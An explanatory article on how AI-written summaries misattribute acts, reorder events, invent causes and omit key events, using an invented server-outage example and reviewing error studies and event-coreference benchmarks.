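# Why AI summaries misreport who did what, when and why in events with several actors

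## What a faithful summary of events has to preserve

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write summaries on a very large scale. People often ask for one after an event such as a computer outage, a contested board meeting, or a week of work by a team of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The reader wants to know who did what, when, and why.

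Models sometimes credit an act to the wrong person, reorder events, state a cause that the original text doesn't support, or omit the event that explains the others. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in model output, includes a checklist for summaries of financial texts that covers wrong names, wrong order and invented causes. It also covers dropped hedges, which turn a tentative claim into a definite one.

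### Four sentences about a server

A small invented incident is enough to show most of this. The source (the text, log or recording that a summary has to report) reads:

> The payment server failed at 09:40 on Tuesday. Ben had restarted it at 09:10. The review traced the failure to a firewall rule that Amara had changed on Monday. Chen undid the change and service returned at 10:05.

A language model might return this summary:

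> After Ben restarted the payment server, it failed. Amara later restored service.

The summary implies that Ben's restart caused the failure by putting one event after the other, but the review did not trace the failure to the restart. It also credits Amara with restoring service, which Chen did, and leaves out Amara's change to the firewall rule on Monday, which brought the server down. A manager who had not read the source would probably still accept the summary, because it is short and grammatical and moves from trouble to recovery. The manager would then thank Amara and speak to Ben about the restart.

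A summary that reads well may still be unfaithful, because readability and faithfulness are separate qualities. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, asked fiction writers to rate summaries of their own unpublished stories separately for coherence, faithfulness and coverage of the plot. Older systems also made errors in fluent prose. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, show several summaries, all fluent and on topic, of a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. In one, the candidate is "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article mentions Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival and nothing in it confirms that he had been mayor.

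### Faithful, true and complete

A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, whether or not the source is true. If a passage describes water as having a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is unfaithful, even though water is odorless (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *FaithBench*). *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summaries would mark this answer as an error because it conflicts with the passage, while a researcher testing general knowledge would accept it because it is true. If the reviewers of the server incident were wrong to blame the firewall rule, a faithful summary would still report that they traced the failure to it.

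A contradicting claim is a claim in a summary that conflicts with the source, such as "Amara later restored service". The research literature calls this an intrinsic error. An unsupported claim is one for which the source gives no ground, such as an added remark that the company lost several large orders because of the outage. The literature calls this an extrinsic error. The meanings of these technical terms have shifted, which matters when comparing figures from different years. When Maynez and colleagues drew the distinction for summaries, intrinsic meant that a model had misused material from the source, and extrinsic that it had brought in material from outside. They counted the phrase "Former London mayoral candidate", applied to Goldsmith, as intrinsic because its terms come from the article, although the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Under the newer definition of Liu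 and colleagues, an intrinsic error has to contradict the source, so the same phrase looks more like an unsupported claim.

Some claims that the source doesn't support are correct, and some readers welcome them. In the London example, one system dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues argued for accepting such additions when they are factual. Bao and colleagues label them "benign" and use another label, "questionable", for cases on which people disagree. For an account of who did what, it is safer to exclude anything the source doesn't support. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell a correct addition from an invented one, and an added cause or culprit does more damage than an added date.

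A summary can mislead even when it contains no false or unsupported claim. For example, a summary might say, "The payment server failed on Tuesday, half an hour after Ben had restarted it. Service returned at 10:05." The source supports every word, but Ben still looks guilty. The fault is an omission, meaning the summary leaves out an event or an actor (a person, organization or AI system that does something in the events) that the account depends on. Every summary leaves things out, and this one can leave out the exact time of Ben's restart without harm, but it needs to include Monday's change. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are hard to catch because a checker can compare a false claim with the source, but a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to check.

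### Five things an account of events carries

A reader of an account of events learns which events occurred, who had which role in them, when they happened, what caused what, and which mentions describe the same event. A summary can get each of these five things wrong separately, and an error typology by Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, has nearly the same categories. Linguists and psychologists use similar lists. *A Hierarchical Distance-dependent Bayesian Model for Event Coreference Resolution* (2015), a paper on matching descriptions of events by computer, treats an event as an action together with its participants, time and location. Wei and Knoeferle (2023), in *Causal inference*, review psychological work in which readers connect events by time, space, cause, motive and the people involved.

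A summary must first preserve the events themselves, because who acted, when and why all depend on what happened. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, the source reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the regulator rejected it. The actor and the date are right, but the rejection never took place.

A role is the part an actor plays in an event, above all whether they did the act or were affected by it. A summary could name Amara, Ben and Chen correctly and still attribute to each of them an act that someone else did. Amara and Chen are easy to confuse because both changed the same firewall rule, Chen to reverse what Amara had done.

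Preserving the order of events is harder than it looks, because writers seldom tell events in the order they happened. The server source opens with the failure at 09:40, goes back half an hour to Ben's restart, and then goes back to Amara's change on Monday. The events happened in the reverse order, which a reader can recover only from the word "had", the clock times and the names of the days.

Texts often leave causes unstated. Wei and Knoeferle discuss the example "Sharon took the aspirins. Her headache went away." Neither sentence states a cause, but readers infer one from what they know about aspirin. In reading experiments that the review describes, people were quicker to answer whether aspirins relieve headaches after reading a causally linked pair of sentences than after a pair linked only in time, which suggests that they had already used that knowledge while reading. Similarly, readers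 of "After Ben restarted the payment server, it failed" infer that the restart caused the failure because they know restarts sometimes go wrong.

This makes the sentence about Ben hard to classify. It is literally correct, because 09:40 comes after 09:10, and a checker that compared only explicit statements with the source would pass it. But it implies that the restart caused the failure, which is at least unsupported. If the reader takes the restart to be the cause instead of the firewall rule, the implied claim contradicts the source. The source does not rule out that the restart played some part, perhaps by bringing the altered rule into force, but it gives no reason to think so.

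Finally, a text often describes one event several times in different words. The relation between such mentions is called event coreference. In the server source, "failed" and "the failure" describe one event, and "the change" that Chen undid is the change Amara made on Monday. The mentions need not share any words. In an example from *A Hierarchical Distance-dependent Bayesian Model for Event Coreference Resolution*, "dropped" and "air strike" both describe a plane bombing the same camp. Copying sentences word for word can still break these links. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) describes summaries made entirely of copied sentences in which a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. A summary made of the first and last sentences of the server source would have this fault, because it would mention "the change" without having introduced it.

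All five kinds of information fit into an event table, a list of events with the actor, act, time and cause of each, and the passage of the source that supports it. For the server incident it looks like this:

| Actor | Act or occurrence | Time | Cause | Passage in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | changed a firewall rule | Monday, no hour given | none given | "a firewall rule that Amara had changed on Monday" |
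| Ben | restarted the payment server | 09:10, by inference on Tuesday | none given | "Ben had restarted it at 09:10" |
| none | the payment server failed | Tuesday, 09:40 | Amara's change, according to the review | "The payment server failed at 09:40 on Tuesday"; "traced the failure to a firewall rule" |
| Chen | undid Amara's change | by 10:05, no exact time given | none given | "Chen undid the change" |
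| none | service returned | 10:05, by inference on Tuesday | Chen's act, implied by "and" | "service returned at 10:05" |
| the reviewers, unnamed | traced the failure to the rule | after the failure, no time given | none given | "The review traced the failure" |

Drawing up the table makes gaps in the source easier to see. It is unclear from the source whether the review came before or after Chen's repair, and only the word "and" links the repair to the return of service. A summarizer that stated the order or a causal link as fact would be adding information, even if the inference was sensible. The table also records who established the cause of the failure.

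### How a language model comes to write a summary

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, nobody writes its rules by hand. During pre-training, the network processes a huge amount of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm adjusts the connections when the prediction is wrong. To write a summary, the model takes in the source and the request and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. Models that "reason" write out intermediate steps first, using the same procedure. This procedure neither requires nor rules out anything like an event table. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025)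 describes experiments in which the company's model Claude had a rhyming word ready before it began the line that the word was to end. When researchers suppressed the planned "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". A model that writes one word at a time may therefore carry information about the whole incident before it writes the first word.

Preference training also pushes a model toward outputs that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) because training a model to imitate human-written text does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly wrong synonym. People compared two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. A second model, the reward model, was trained to predict those choices by giving each summary a score *r*. The predicted probability that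 people would prefer summary A to summary B was σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers then adjusted the summarizer to produce higher-scoring summaries, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They judged quality by how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. But the reward model gives one score to the whole summary. If the people comparing summaries miss a wrong name in an otherwise pleasant paragraph, the reward model is trained on a choice that did not take the error into account.

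To find out what a model has registered about a source, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text). *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard recipe. For the server case, a researcher would collect many short incident reports in which different people restore service, run each through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher would then train the probe to identify who restored service from those activations alone, and test it on new reports. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it when it writes, a limit that *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as well established. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple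 to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

### Three possible explanations

A model given all four sentences could still write that Amara restored service for several reasons. It may have failed to represent the events. Researchers call a model's internal link between an entity and what the text says about it a binding, and here the binding between Chen and the repair would be missing or wrong. Alternatively, the model may have held the correct binding but not used it when it produced the name. Or training may have favored a simpler story in which one person breaks the server, another fixes it, and Monday's firewall rule is left out.

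These explanations can overlap, since a tendency toward simple stories, learned in training, could be one reason a model leaves correct information unused. But they predict different results. If the model never represented Chen's act, it should be wrong about who restored service as often when asked directly as when summarizing, and a well-designed probe should find nothing. If the model did represent the act, the probe should find it, and the model may well name Chen when asked directly. If preference training causes the error, the error should be more common after that training than before it, and changing what raters reward should reduce it.

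## How often summaries get events wrong, and in what ways

These explanations predict different errors, so it matters which errors models make and how often. Researchers have counted errors in summaries of short stories, novels, films, news articles and conversations. Their counts differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

### Judges who knew the story

Two studies from 2024 relied on people who already knew the source. The models they tested are long out of date, so the error rates don't apply to current models, but the studies are still a good guide to what informed readers object to.

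In a study by Subbiah and colleagues, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each made mistakes in more than half of their summaries of short stories. Nine writers rated the summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories, none longer than about 9,900 tokens, for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The writers gave the top mark, which meant that everything in the summary was correct, to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's.

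Seven of the writers also highlighted individual errors. They found 104 errors of faithfulness: 39 about what a character did, 23 about what a character felt, 18 about who or what a character was, 15 about causes, and 9 about the setting, including when and where events happened. In one story, the words "The cold settled into me" imply that the narrator dies on a summit. The summary instead described this as the narrator's decision to stay there.

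Llama made 15 of the 18 errors about who a character was. It couldn't process the longer stories whole, so the researchers split them into pieces, had the model summarize each piece, and then had it combine those summaries into a shorter one. In the process, the model sometimes merged two characters or split one in two. GPT-4 and Claude, which read each story in one go, together made the other three errors. Anyone who summarizes a long log piece by piece risks the same errors with people who have similar jobs.

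In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied summaries of whole books rather than stories. They had five models summarize 26 recent novels and recruited 14 readers who had already read one or more of them for pleasure. GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims, which the readers checked against the books. The readers accepted 69% of the claims from the weakest model, Mixtral, and 91% from the strongest, Claude 3 Opus. Only five summaries had no faulty claims.

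The researchers then sorted 205 of the claims that readers had marked unfaithful. About 39% were about the state of a character or relationship, 32% were about events, and 11% were about causes and effects. In one summary, a mother discovers the theft of her daughter's manuscript and confronts the thief, but the confrontation never happens in the book. In another, a man becomes a suspect because the murders were meticulous, whereas in the book he becomes a suspect because he had abused a woman.

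The readers also commented on each set of claims as a whole. They complained about chronology in 33% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's, with the other models in between, and about omissions in 52% to 85% of summaries, depending on the model. Checking claims one at a time can miss both faults, since every claim can be true even when the events are out of order or the decisive one is missing.

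### Models as judges

Paying people to judge summaries is expensive. Kim and colleagues spent about $5,200 on readers for their 26 books, and later researchers have mostly used a language model as the judge instead.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave models full novels of about 100,000 tokens and asked for summaries that answered specific questions rather than covering the whole book. They used 16 novels and 814 questions, each question based on a passage of about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o checked every sentence of the answers against the relevant passage and rejected more than 40%. It classed 95% of the errors as claims the passage did not support and 5% as claims that contradicted it. Of the contradicting claims, 54% had a wrong relation, such as the wrong verb, and 45% a wrong entity, such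 as the wrong name or number, so wrong entities made up just over 2% of all errors.

The 95% figure should be treated with caution because GPT-4o had only one passage, while the summarizing model had the whole novel. If the model answered a question about chapter 3 with a true detail from chapter 20, GPT-4o would have found no support for it. Some of the other results are consistent with this possibility. In answers to questions about the plot, sentences that matched none of the key facts listed for the passage passed only 27% of the time, compared with 50% to 60% for the rest. The model may have made up the content of those sentences or taken it from elsewhere in the novel.

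Deng and colleagues tested their judge against three experts, and its verdicts agreed with the experts' 91.6% of the time. But the test covered only whether a sentence was faithful, not whether GPT-4o had classified the errors correctly.

*CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026), a study of film summaries, includes the most recent models. It gave nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, only a film's subtitles. Each model wrote a short plot of 45 to 80 words, which sets out the premise, and a synopsis of 180 to 300 words, which follows the story to its end. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tagged the errors. It found a missing major event in 79.7% of the synopses, an invented event in 71.1%, a wrong relationship in 33.5%, weak causality in 31.8%, and a wrong order of events in 10.4%. The error types tagged in both tasks were less common in the short plots, where 27.0%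 had an invented event and 6.7% a wrong relationship.

These percentages pool strong and weak models. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol's synopses averaged 3.40 and Llama 4 Scout's 1.67, so the best models presumably made fewer errors than the pooled figures suggest. The judge compared each synopsis with a reference synopsis and did not have the subtitles, so it could treat an event from the film as invented if the reference left it out. The references are several times longer than the models' word limit, so even a careful summary had to leave out something that the judge might call major. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, came within one point of Luna's score for 98% of the synopses it checked, but that comparison did not cover the tags.

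None of the tags covers acts credited to the wrong character. A summary stating that Amara restored service describes something Amara never did, so a judge could reasonably tag it as an invented event. That 71.1% probably includes some swapped actors.

*Llamas Don’t Understand Fiction*, by Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues, directly tested how well summaries report who killed whom. A specialist had recorded the victim, killer and manner of death for 246 deaths in 59 pieces of fan fiction based on Greek myths. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, summarized each story and then listed the deaths from their own summaries. From an ordinary summary, they recovered only about a quarter of the victims. The victims they did name were correct about 85% of the time, and the killers were correct 74% of the time for Llama and 59% for DeepSeek.

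Missing deaths were thus the main problem, but the killers named were also often wrong. The models may have made some of these mistakes when listing the deaths rather than when writing the summaries. They did better when the researchers asked for a summary that reported the deaths, recovering 42% to 44% of the victims, more than they found when working from the full story.

### Why the counts disagree

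The table sets out what the four main studies compared and how they treated two kinds of fault.

| Study | Judge | What the judge compared the summary with | Omissions | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and colleagues | the author | the author's own story | no count of missing events | no separate category |
| Kim and colleagues | a reader of the book | the whole book | 52–85% of summaries, by model | 33–62% of summaries, by model |
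| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4o | one passage of the novel | measured as the share of key facts recovered | no separate category |
| Nayeem and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | a reference synopsis | 79.7% of synopses | 10.4% of synopses |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. A reader of the novel would call the claim about the missing confrontation false. GPT-4o, using the categories of Deng and colleagues, could also class it as unsupported, because the text contains no such scene. Novels seldom state what did not happen, so an invented event is usually absent from the text rather than explicitly contradicted by it. The "event" errors in one study and the "unsupported" errors in another may therefore be largely the same kind of mistake.

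How common an error looks also depends on whether it is measured by its share of error tags or by the share of summaries containing it. Wrong order accounted for 3% of all error tags on the film synopses but appeared in 10.4% of the synopses.

The judges differ as well. When Subbiah and colleagues had Claude 2.1 mark the summaries, it gave 85% of them the top mark for faithfulness, while the writers gave it to 27%. Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus an entire book and had it check one claim at a time, but it still did poorly at finding unfaithful claims, with an F1 score of 0.58. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Newer judges may well do better. Still, we can't tell from the two studies whether the difference between 33–62% for wrong order in the novels and 10.4% in the films reflects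 better summarizers, a judge that misses more errors, or the fact that subtitles reach the model in the order of the film.

Genre affects how well these numbers apply to a workplace incident. Fiction is full of feelings and hints, and half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues sorted took indirect reasoning to refute. An incident log has fewer hints, more clock times, and more people doing similar things to the same machine. I expect a summary of such a log to contain fewer errors about feelings but at least as many about who did what.

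Models may also already know the films they are asked to summarize. Nayeem and colleagues gave five models only the title and year of 50 films. GPT-5.6 Sol's synopses scored 3.54, slightly higher than the 3.38 it had earned when working from the subtitles. A model can evidently fill in a famous plot from what it learned in training, but it can't do this for a private incident.

Stored knowledge can also mislead a model. For 20 films, the researchers swapped the names of two central characters throughout the subtitles and the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol's synopsis score fell from 3.30 to 2.70, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 3.55 to 2.80. The events hadn't changed, so a model that relied only on the subtitles should have scored about the same. Familiarity with the film may explain the drop, but the swap also disturbed other cues, such as whether a name fits the character's gender. For the other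 three models, the overall drop was small enough to be due to chance.

### Length, position and number of documents

Longer sources do not always lead to worse summaries. Subbiah and colleagues found no decline in summaries by GPT-4 and Claude as stories grew to nearly 10,000 tokens. An event's position in the source can matter more than the source's length.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, had models summarize sets of documents or the sections of one long article. In four of six collections, the summaries were generally less faithful to the middle documents or sections than to the first and last. The researchers scored faithfulness with an automatic checker, and matched each summary sentence to the document or section that supported it best, so one did not score badly just because the summary had skipped it.

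Moving the important documents gave less consistent results. In one collection of scientific texts, GPT-4o's faithfulness score was 67.6 with the most important documents first, 62.1 with them in the middle and 68.2 with them last. In another collection, with 100 documents per summary, the scores were 62.7, 66.5 and 84.6, so the end was by far the best position and the beginning the worst. The checker is also imprecise, so the results support general caution about position better than they support any exact figure. Its balanced accuracy against human judgments averaged only 63%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed, so guessing would give 50%.

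Other studies also found that models favor the end of the source. Readers in *FABLES* found that Claude 3 Opus overemphasized the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries. When Deng and colleagues asked about the plot, the models recovered 47% of the key facts from the last fifth of a novel and 38% to 40% from each of the other fifths. This bias is a problem for incident reports, where the repair usually comes at the end and the cause much earlier.

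Adding documents seems to produce more omissions but not necessarily more false claims. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to list the information on a given subtopic in a set of news articles or conversations. As the sets grew from two documents to ten, the models recovered less of the relevant information. The share of their statements that the researchers counted as hallucinated changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The documents were artificial and never contradicted one another as real witnesses do, so the models had fewer chances to go wrong.

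The researchers in that study counted a point as hallucinated if it matched nothing on the reference list for the subtopic, even if it was true. By that measure, up to 45% of the content was hallucinated in summaries of news and up to 75% in summaries of conversations. When the researchers examined more than 700 points by hand, using sets of two documents, most of the failures were bland or off the subject. In the news summaries, fabrications made up between 0% and 9% of each model's errors.

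In a larger group, 9% to 37% of the errors, the models subtly distorted details, for example by restating an individual's opinion as a general claim. If Ben told a meeting that the firewall rules were badly documented, a summary that said only "the firewall rules were badly documented" would stay close to his words but present his opinion as a finding. Belem and colleagues did not count such lost attributions separately, so their figures don't show how often a meeting summary misreports who said what.

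They also tested requests that presuppose something the source lacks. They asked for points on a subtopic that none of the documents discussed, and told the models to answer that they had found nothing if the documents didn't cover it. GPT-4o still wrote a summary in about 44% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in about 79%. Similarly, a model asked why a server failed may invent a cause when the log gives none.

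### Which errors a reader would notice

By these counts, swapped actors and reordered events are rarer than omissions and inventions. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because a judge can count a swapped actor as an invented event, and checking claims one at a time can miss events told in the wrong order.

Both errors may also be harder to notice than an invention. "Amara later restored service" contains a real name and a real act, and a manager who searched the source for either would find it, whereas an invented lawsuit would puzzle anyone who had been there. Confusion between characters also accounted for about 13% of the automatic checker's mistakes that researchers analyzed in *FABLES*.

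It is less clear whether such errors are harder to notice than omissions. Kim and colleagues suggest that omissions may be harder to detect than false claims, which is plausible for a reader who has only the summary. But omissions may be easier to detect when the reader has a list of the facts that belong in the summary. Crowd workers in a study by Deng and colleagues agreed with experts 86.8% of the time when judging whether a fact on such a list appeared in a summary, compared with 67.8% when judging whether a passage of the novel supported a summary sentence.

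## Linking different mentions of the same event and actor

A source may mention events forty times but describe only ten distinct events, so anyone who builds an event table from it must first decide which mentions belong in the same row. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for turning text into records of events, describes several kinds of clue that help. The wording may match, the people and places may be compatible, and the times may agree. It also matters whether the text presents the event as real, since a planned restart is not the same event as a restart that took place. These clues often conflict, as when Ben's restart and the server's failure involve the same machine on the same morning but are separate events half an hour apart.

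### Merging and splitting

One kind of mistake is to merge two events into one. A model that treats Amara's change to the firewall rule and Chen's reversal of it as a single change, involving both people and ending with service restored, may well write that Amara restored service. Merging the restart with the failure would lead the model to write, also falsely, that Ben brought the server down.

The opposite mistake is to split one event into two. Suppose a notice to customers mentions "Tuesday's incident" without giving a time. A model that takes this for a separate event could report that the server failed twice on Tuesday. Splitting also separates related facts. If the model links the firewall rule to "the failure" and the list of affected customers to "Tuesday's incident", its summary could describe an incident with affected customers but no known cause.

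Models make the same mistakes with actors. *Story Ribbons* (Yeh, Menon and colleagues, 2025) used language models to chart the paths of characters through novels and plays. On a first pass through the scenes, GPT-4o mini often failed to recognize that different names, such as Jane, Jane Bennet and Miss Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, belonged to one character. A summary based on that output could present one major character as three minor ones. The researchers added a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to group the duplicate names.

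Grouping by name alone, however, can merge different people. Lady Catherine de Bourgh addresses Jane's sister Elizabeth as "Miss Bennet" too, so a list that assigned every "Miss Bennet" to Jane would credit her with Elizabeth's defiance of Lady Catherine. Workplace logs have the same problem. Chen may appear under her name, an account name or "the on-call engineer", which will refer to somebody else next week.

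### How a good score can include a bad merger

Researchers usually score a system by comparing its groups of mentions with groups that people made. Suppose the documents about the server incident contain five mentions: "failed", "the outage", "Tuesday's incident", "restarted" and "restored". The first three describe one event, "restarted" describes Ben's restart, and "restored" describes the return of service. A system groups the first three together but wrongly adds "restarted".

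A common measure called B-cubed takes the mentions one at a time. The precision for a mention is the share of its group that describes the same event as it does, counting the mention itself. Its recall is the share of all mentions of that event that the group contains. "Failed", "the outage" and "Tuesday's incident" are each in a group of four where three mentions belong together, so each has a precision of 3/4. "Restarted" is in the same group but is the only mention of the restart, so its precision is 1/4. "Restored" is correctly on its own and has a precision of 1. The average is:

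(3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1/4 + 1) / 5 = 0.70

Recall is 1.00 because the system separated no mentions that belong together. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 1.40 / 1.70, or 0.82.

The score looks respectable even though the system has merged Ben's act with the failure. The table shows how little the score reflects this harm by comparing the system with one that makes the opposite mistake and one that does nothing. The last column gives CoNLL F1, the figure that most papers report. It is the average of the F1 scores from B-cubed, MUC (which counts links between mentions) and CEAF-e (which matches whole groups).

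| What the system does with the five mentions | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds "restarted" to the failure | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| treats "Tuesday's incident" as a separate event | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| links nothing | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The system that splits the failure scores higher on B-cubed, while the one that attributes it to Ben scores higher on CoNLL F1. Neither measure accounts for who did what, so a merger that changes the culprit lowers the score no more than a harmless merger of the same size.

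The system that links nothing still gets 0.75 on B-cubed, because it is always right about events with only one mention. Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026) left such events out of their tests in *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* to avoid inflated scores of this kind. But doing so here would hide the mistake about Ben, because without "restarted" and "restored" the first system has nothing left to confuse and scores 1.00. In an incident report, an act that the source mentions only once may explain the rest. Someone choosing a system for such reports would learn more from reading the groups it wrongly merged than from its average score.

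### What the test collections contain

For years, researchers have tested event coreference mainly on ECB+, a collection of news articles. Zhukova and colleagues converted ECB+ and 11 other English collections to one format and scored them in the same way. They also applied a simple rule to each collection, grouping all mentions whose main word has the same dictionary form. The rule would group "failed" with "fails" but link none of the five server mentions. The table gives the rule's CoNLL F1 on events, as a percentage, for six of the collections that include events.

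| Collection | Texts | Documents | Event mentions | Distinct events | Who or what linked the mentions | Score of the same-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB+ | news on many topics | 976 | 4,999 | 936 | people | 61 |
| Gun Violence Corpus | news about shootings | 510 | 7,284 | 1,679 | people | 53 |
| WEC-Eng | Wikipedia | 37,129 | 43,672 | 7,597 | software, from Wikipedia's pages | 83 |
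| Football Coreference Corpus | sports news | 428 | 3,561 | 469 | people | 65 |
| ECB+META | part of ECB+, reworded | 402 | 2,182 | 384 | people, for ECB+ | 28 |
| NewsWCL50r | political news | 50 | 1,773 | 59 | people | 30 |

ECB+ includes pairs of similar incidents, such as earthquakes in Indonesia in 2009 and 2013, so that systems have to tell them apart. The articles in the Gun Violence Corpus describe many shootings in nearly the same words, and each main word is shared by about 16 events on average, compared with about two in ECB+. A server log is similar, since "restarted" may appear in it every day.

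WEC-Eng is far larger because its makers built it automatically, using Wikipedia pages about events to group the mentions. Its mentions of an event tend to use the same words, which is why the simple rule does so well. The newer collections remove this overlap in wording. For ECB+META, researchers had GPT-4 replace the event mentions in ECB+ with metaphors, and the rule's score fell from 61 to 28. NewsWCL50r, a 2026 revision of an older collection, includes the different loaded terms that political reporters use for the same event.

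These collections also follow different rules. In ECB+, two mentions count as the same event only if the participants, place and time match too. NewsWCL50r also links mentions that refer to nearly the same thing. In some collections, annotators marked the shortest phrase that names an event, and in others the longest.

Scores also depend on how many documents a system has to search at once. In the Football Coreference Corpus, the same-word rule scored 65 when Zhukova and colleagues tested each small set of related articles separately, and 41 when they pooled the whole collection, so two papers could report these different scores for the same system. Zhukova and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of three collections, in which systems did well only on the collection they were developed for.

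None of the 12 collections contains incident logs. Most of the texts are news, and the one collection of emails links mentions of the same person or thing but not mentions of the same event. A high score on any of them is therefore weak evidence about how a system would handle a week of server messages.

### Language models and specialized systems

Specialized systems learn from thousands of mentions that people have already grouped. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report one of the strongest recent results in *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*, with a CoNLL F1 of 88.4 on ECB+ and 85.2 on the Gun Violence Corpus. These scores may not be directly comparable with those for the same-word rule, because Zhukova and colleagues left out events with a single mention and averaged over separate sets of articles.

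Earlier systems relied too much on whether the words naming the events matched, and Yao and colleagues designed theirs to correct this. In the training data, mentions of one event usually have similar words and mentions of different events usually don't, so a system can score well while making little use of information about who was involved. The researchers estimated how much the event word alone influenced each decision and reduced that influence, giving more weight to participants, time and place. Systems that process incident reports need the same correction, because two restarts by different people share the same word and can be told apart only by details such as who did them and when.

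General-purpose language models did poorly at linking mentions at first. The obvious method is to ask a model whether each pair of mentions refers to the same event, and *Linear Cross-document Event Coreference Resolution with X-AMR* (2024) cites poor results from trying this with GPT. The method also requires many queries, since 1,000 mentions make 499,500 pairs.

Combining the two kinds of model worked better than using either alone. In *Synergetic Event Understanding*, Min, Guo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 explain each mention in the context of its article, then add details about the people and the date. A much smaller model, trained on grouped mentions, read the explanation along with the article and decided which mentions matched. This improved on the best previous scores by 1 point on ECB+, 2.7 on the Gun Violence Corpus and 7 on the Football Coreference Corpus. Min and colleagues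 argue that a few examples in a prompt can't convey all the rules that annotators followed. If so, a language model may score low partly because its prompt leaves out some of those rules, rather than because it mixes up the events.

More recent evidence suggests that models have more trouble finding matching passages than judging them. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave 14 open models two accounts of the same event or topic and asked them to extract every pair of clauses that agreed, every pair that conflicted, and everything that appeared in only one account. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 score of 61% for agreements and 49% for conflicts, but more than 75% for information found in only one account. Even small models did much better when they were given the pairs and only had to decide whether the clauses agreed or conflicted.

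The test involved matching facts as well as events, and other language models had produced most of the answer key, although human checkers agreed with 83% to 96% of the items they examined, depending on the type. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which in a pilot had made the outputs longer without improving them. Still, the result supports searching for candidate pairs first, then asking a model about each one. An 8-billion-parameter model gained roughly 19 to 28 points on agreements and conflicts after training on the task.

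None of these event tests included the strongest proprietary models of 2026, which may well do better.

### Tracking people and things

A yearly multilingual competition provides the most regular comparison of language models with specialized systems. Systems must link mentions of the same entity, such as a person, place or object, though a few of the competition's datasets also mark some references to events. The results therefore mainly measure how well systems keep track of the actors.

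*Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CoNLL F1 of 75.84 for the best specialized system and 62.96 for the best language model. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap a year later. The best specialized system scored 77.11, and a version of Gemma 3 trained for the task scored 74.32. These two systems were within a point of each other on two of the three English collections.

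In 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46.19 with only instructions and a few examples, while the organizers' simple baseline system, which was trained on the competition's data, scored 54.54. The Claude entry did especially badly with subjects that languages such as Spanish and Czech leave unspoken, so its average is a poor guide to its performance in English. Prompting did beat the baseline in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only examples, scored 61.74 against that year's baseline of 56.01.

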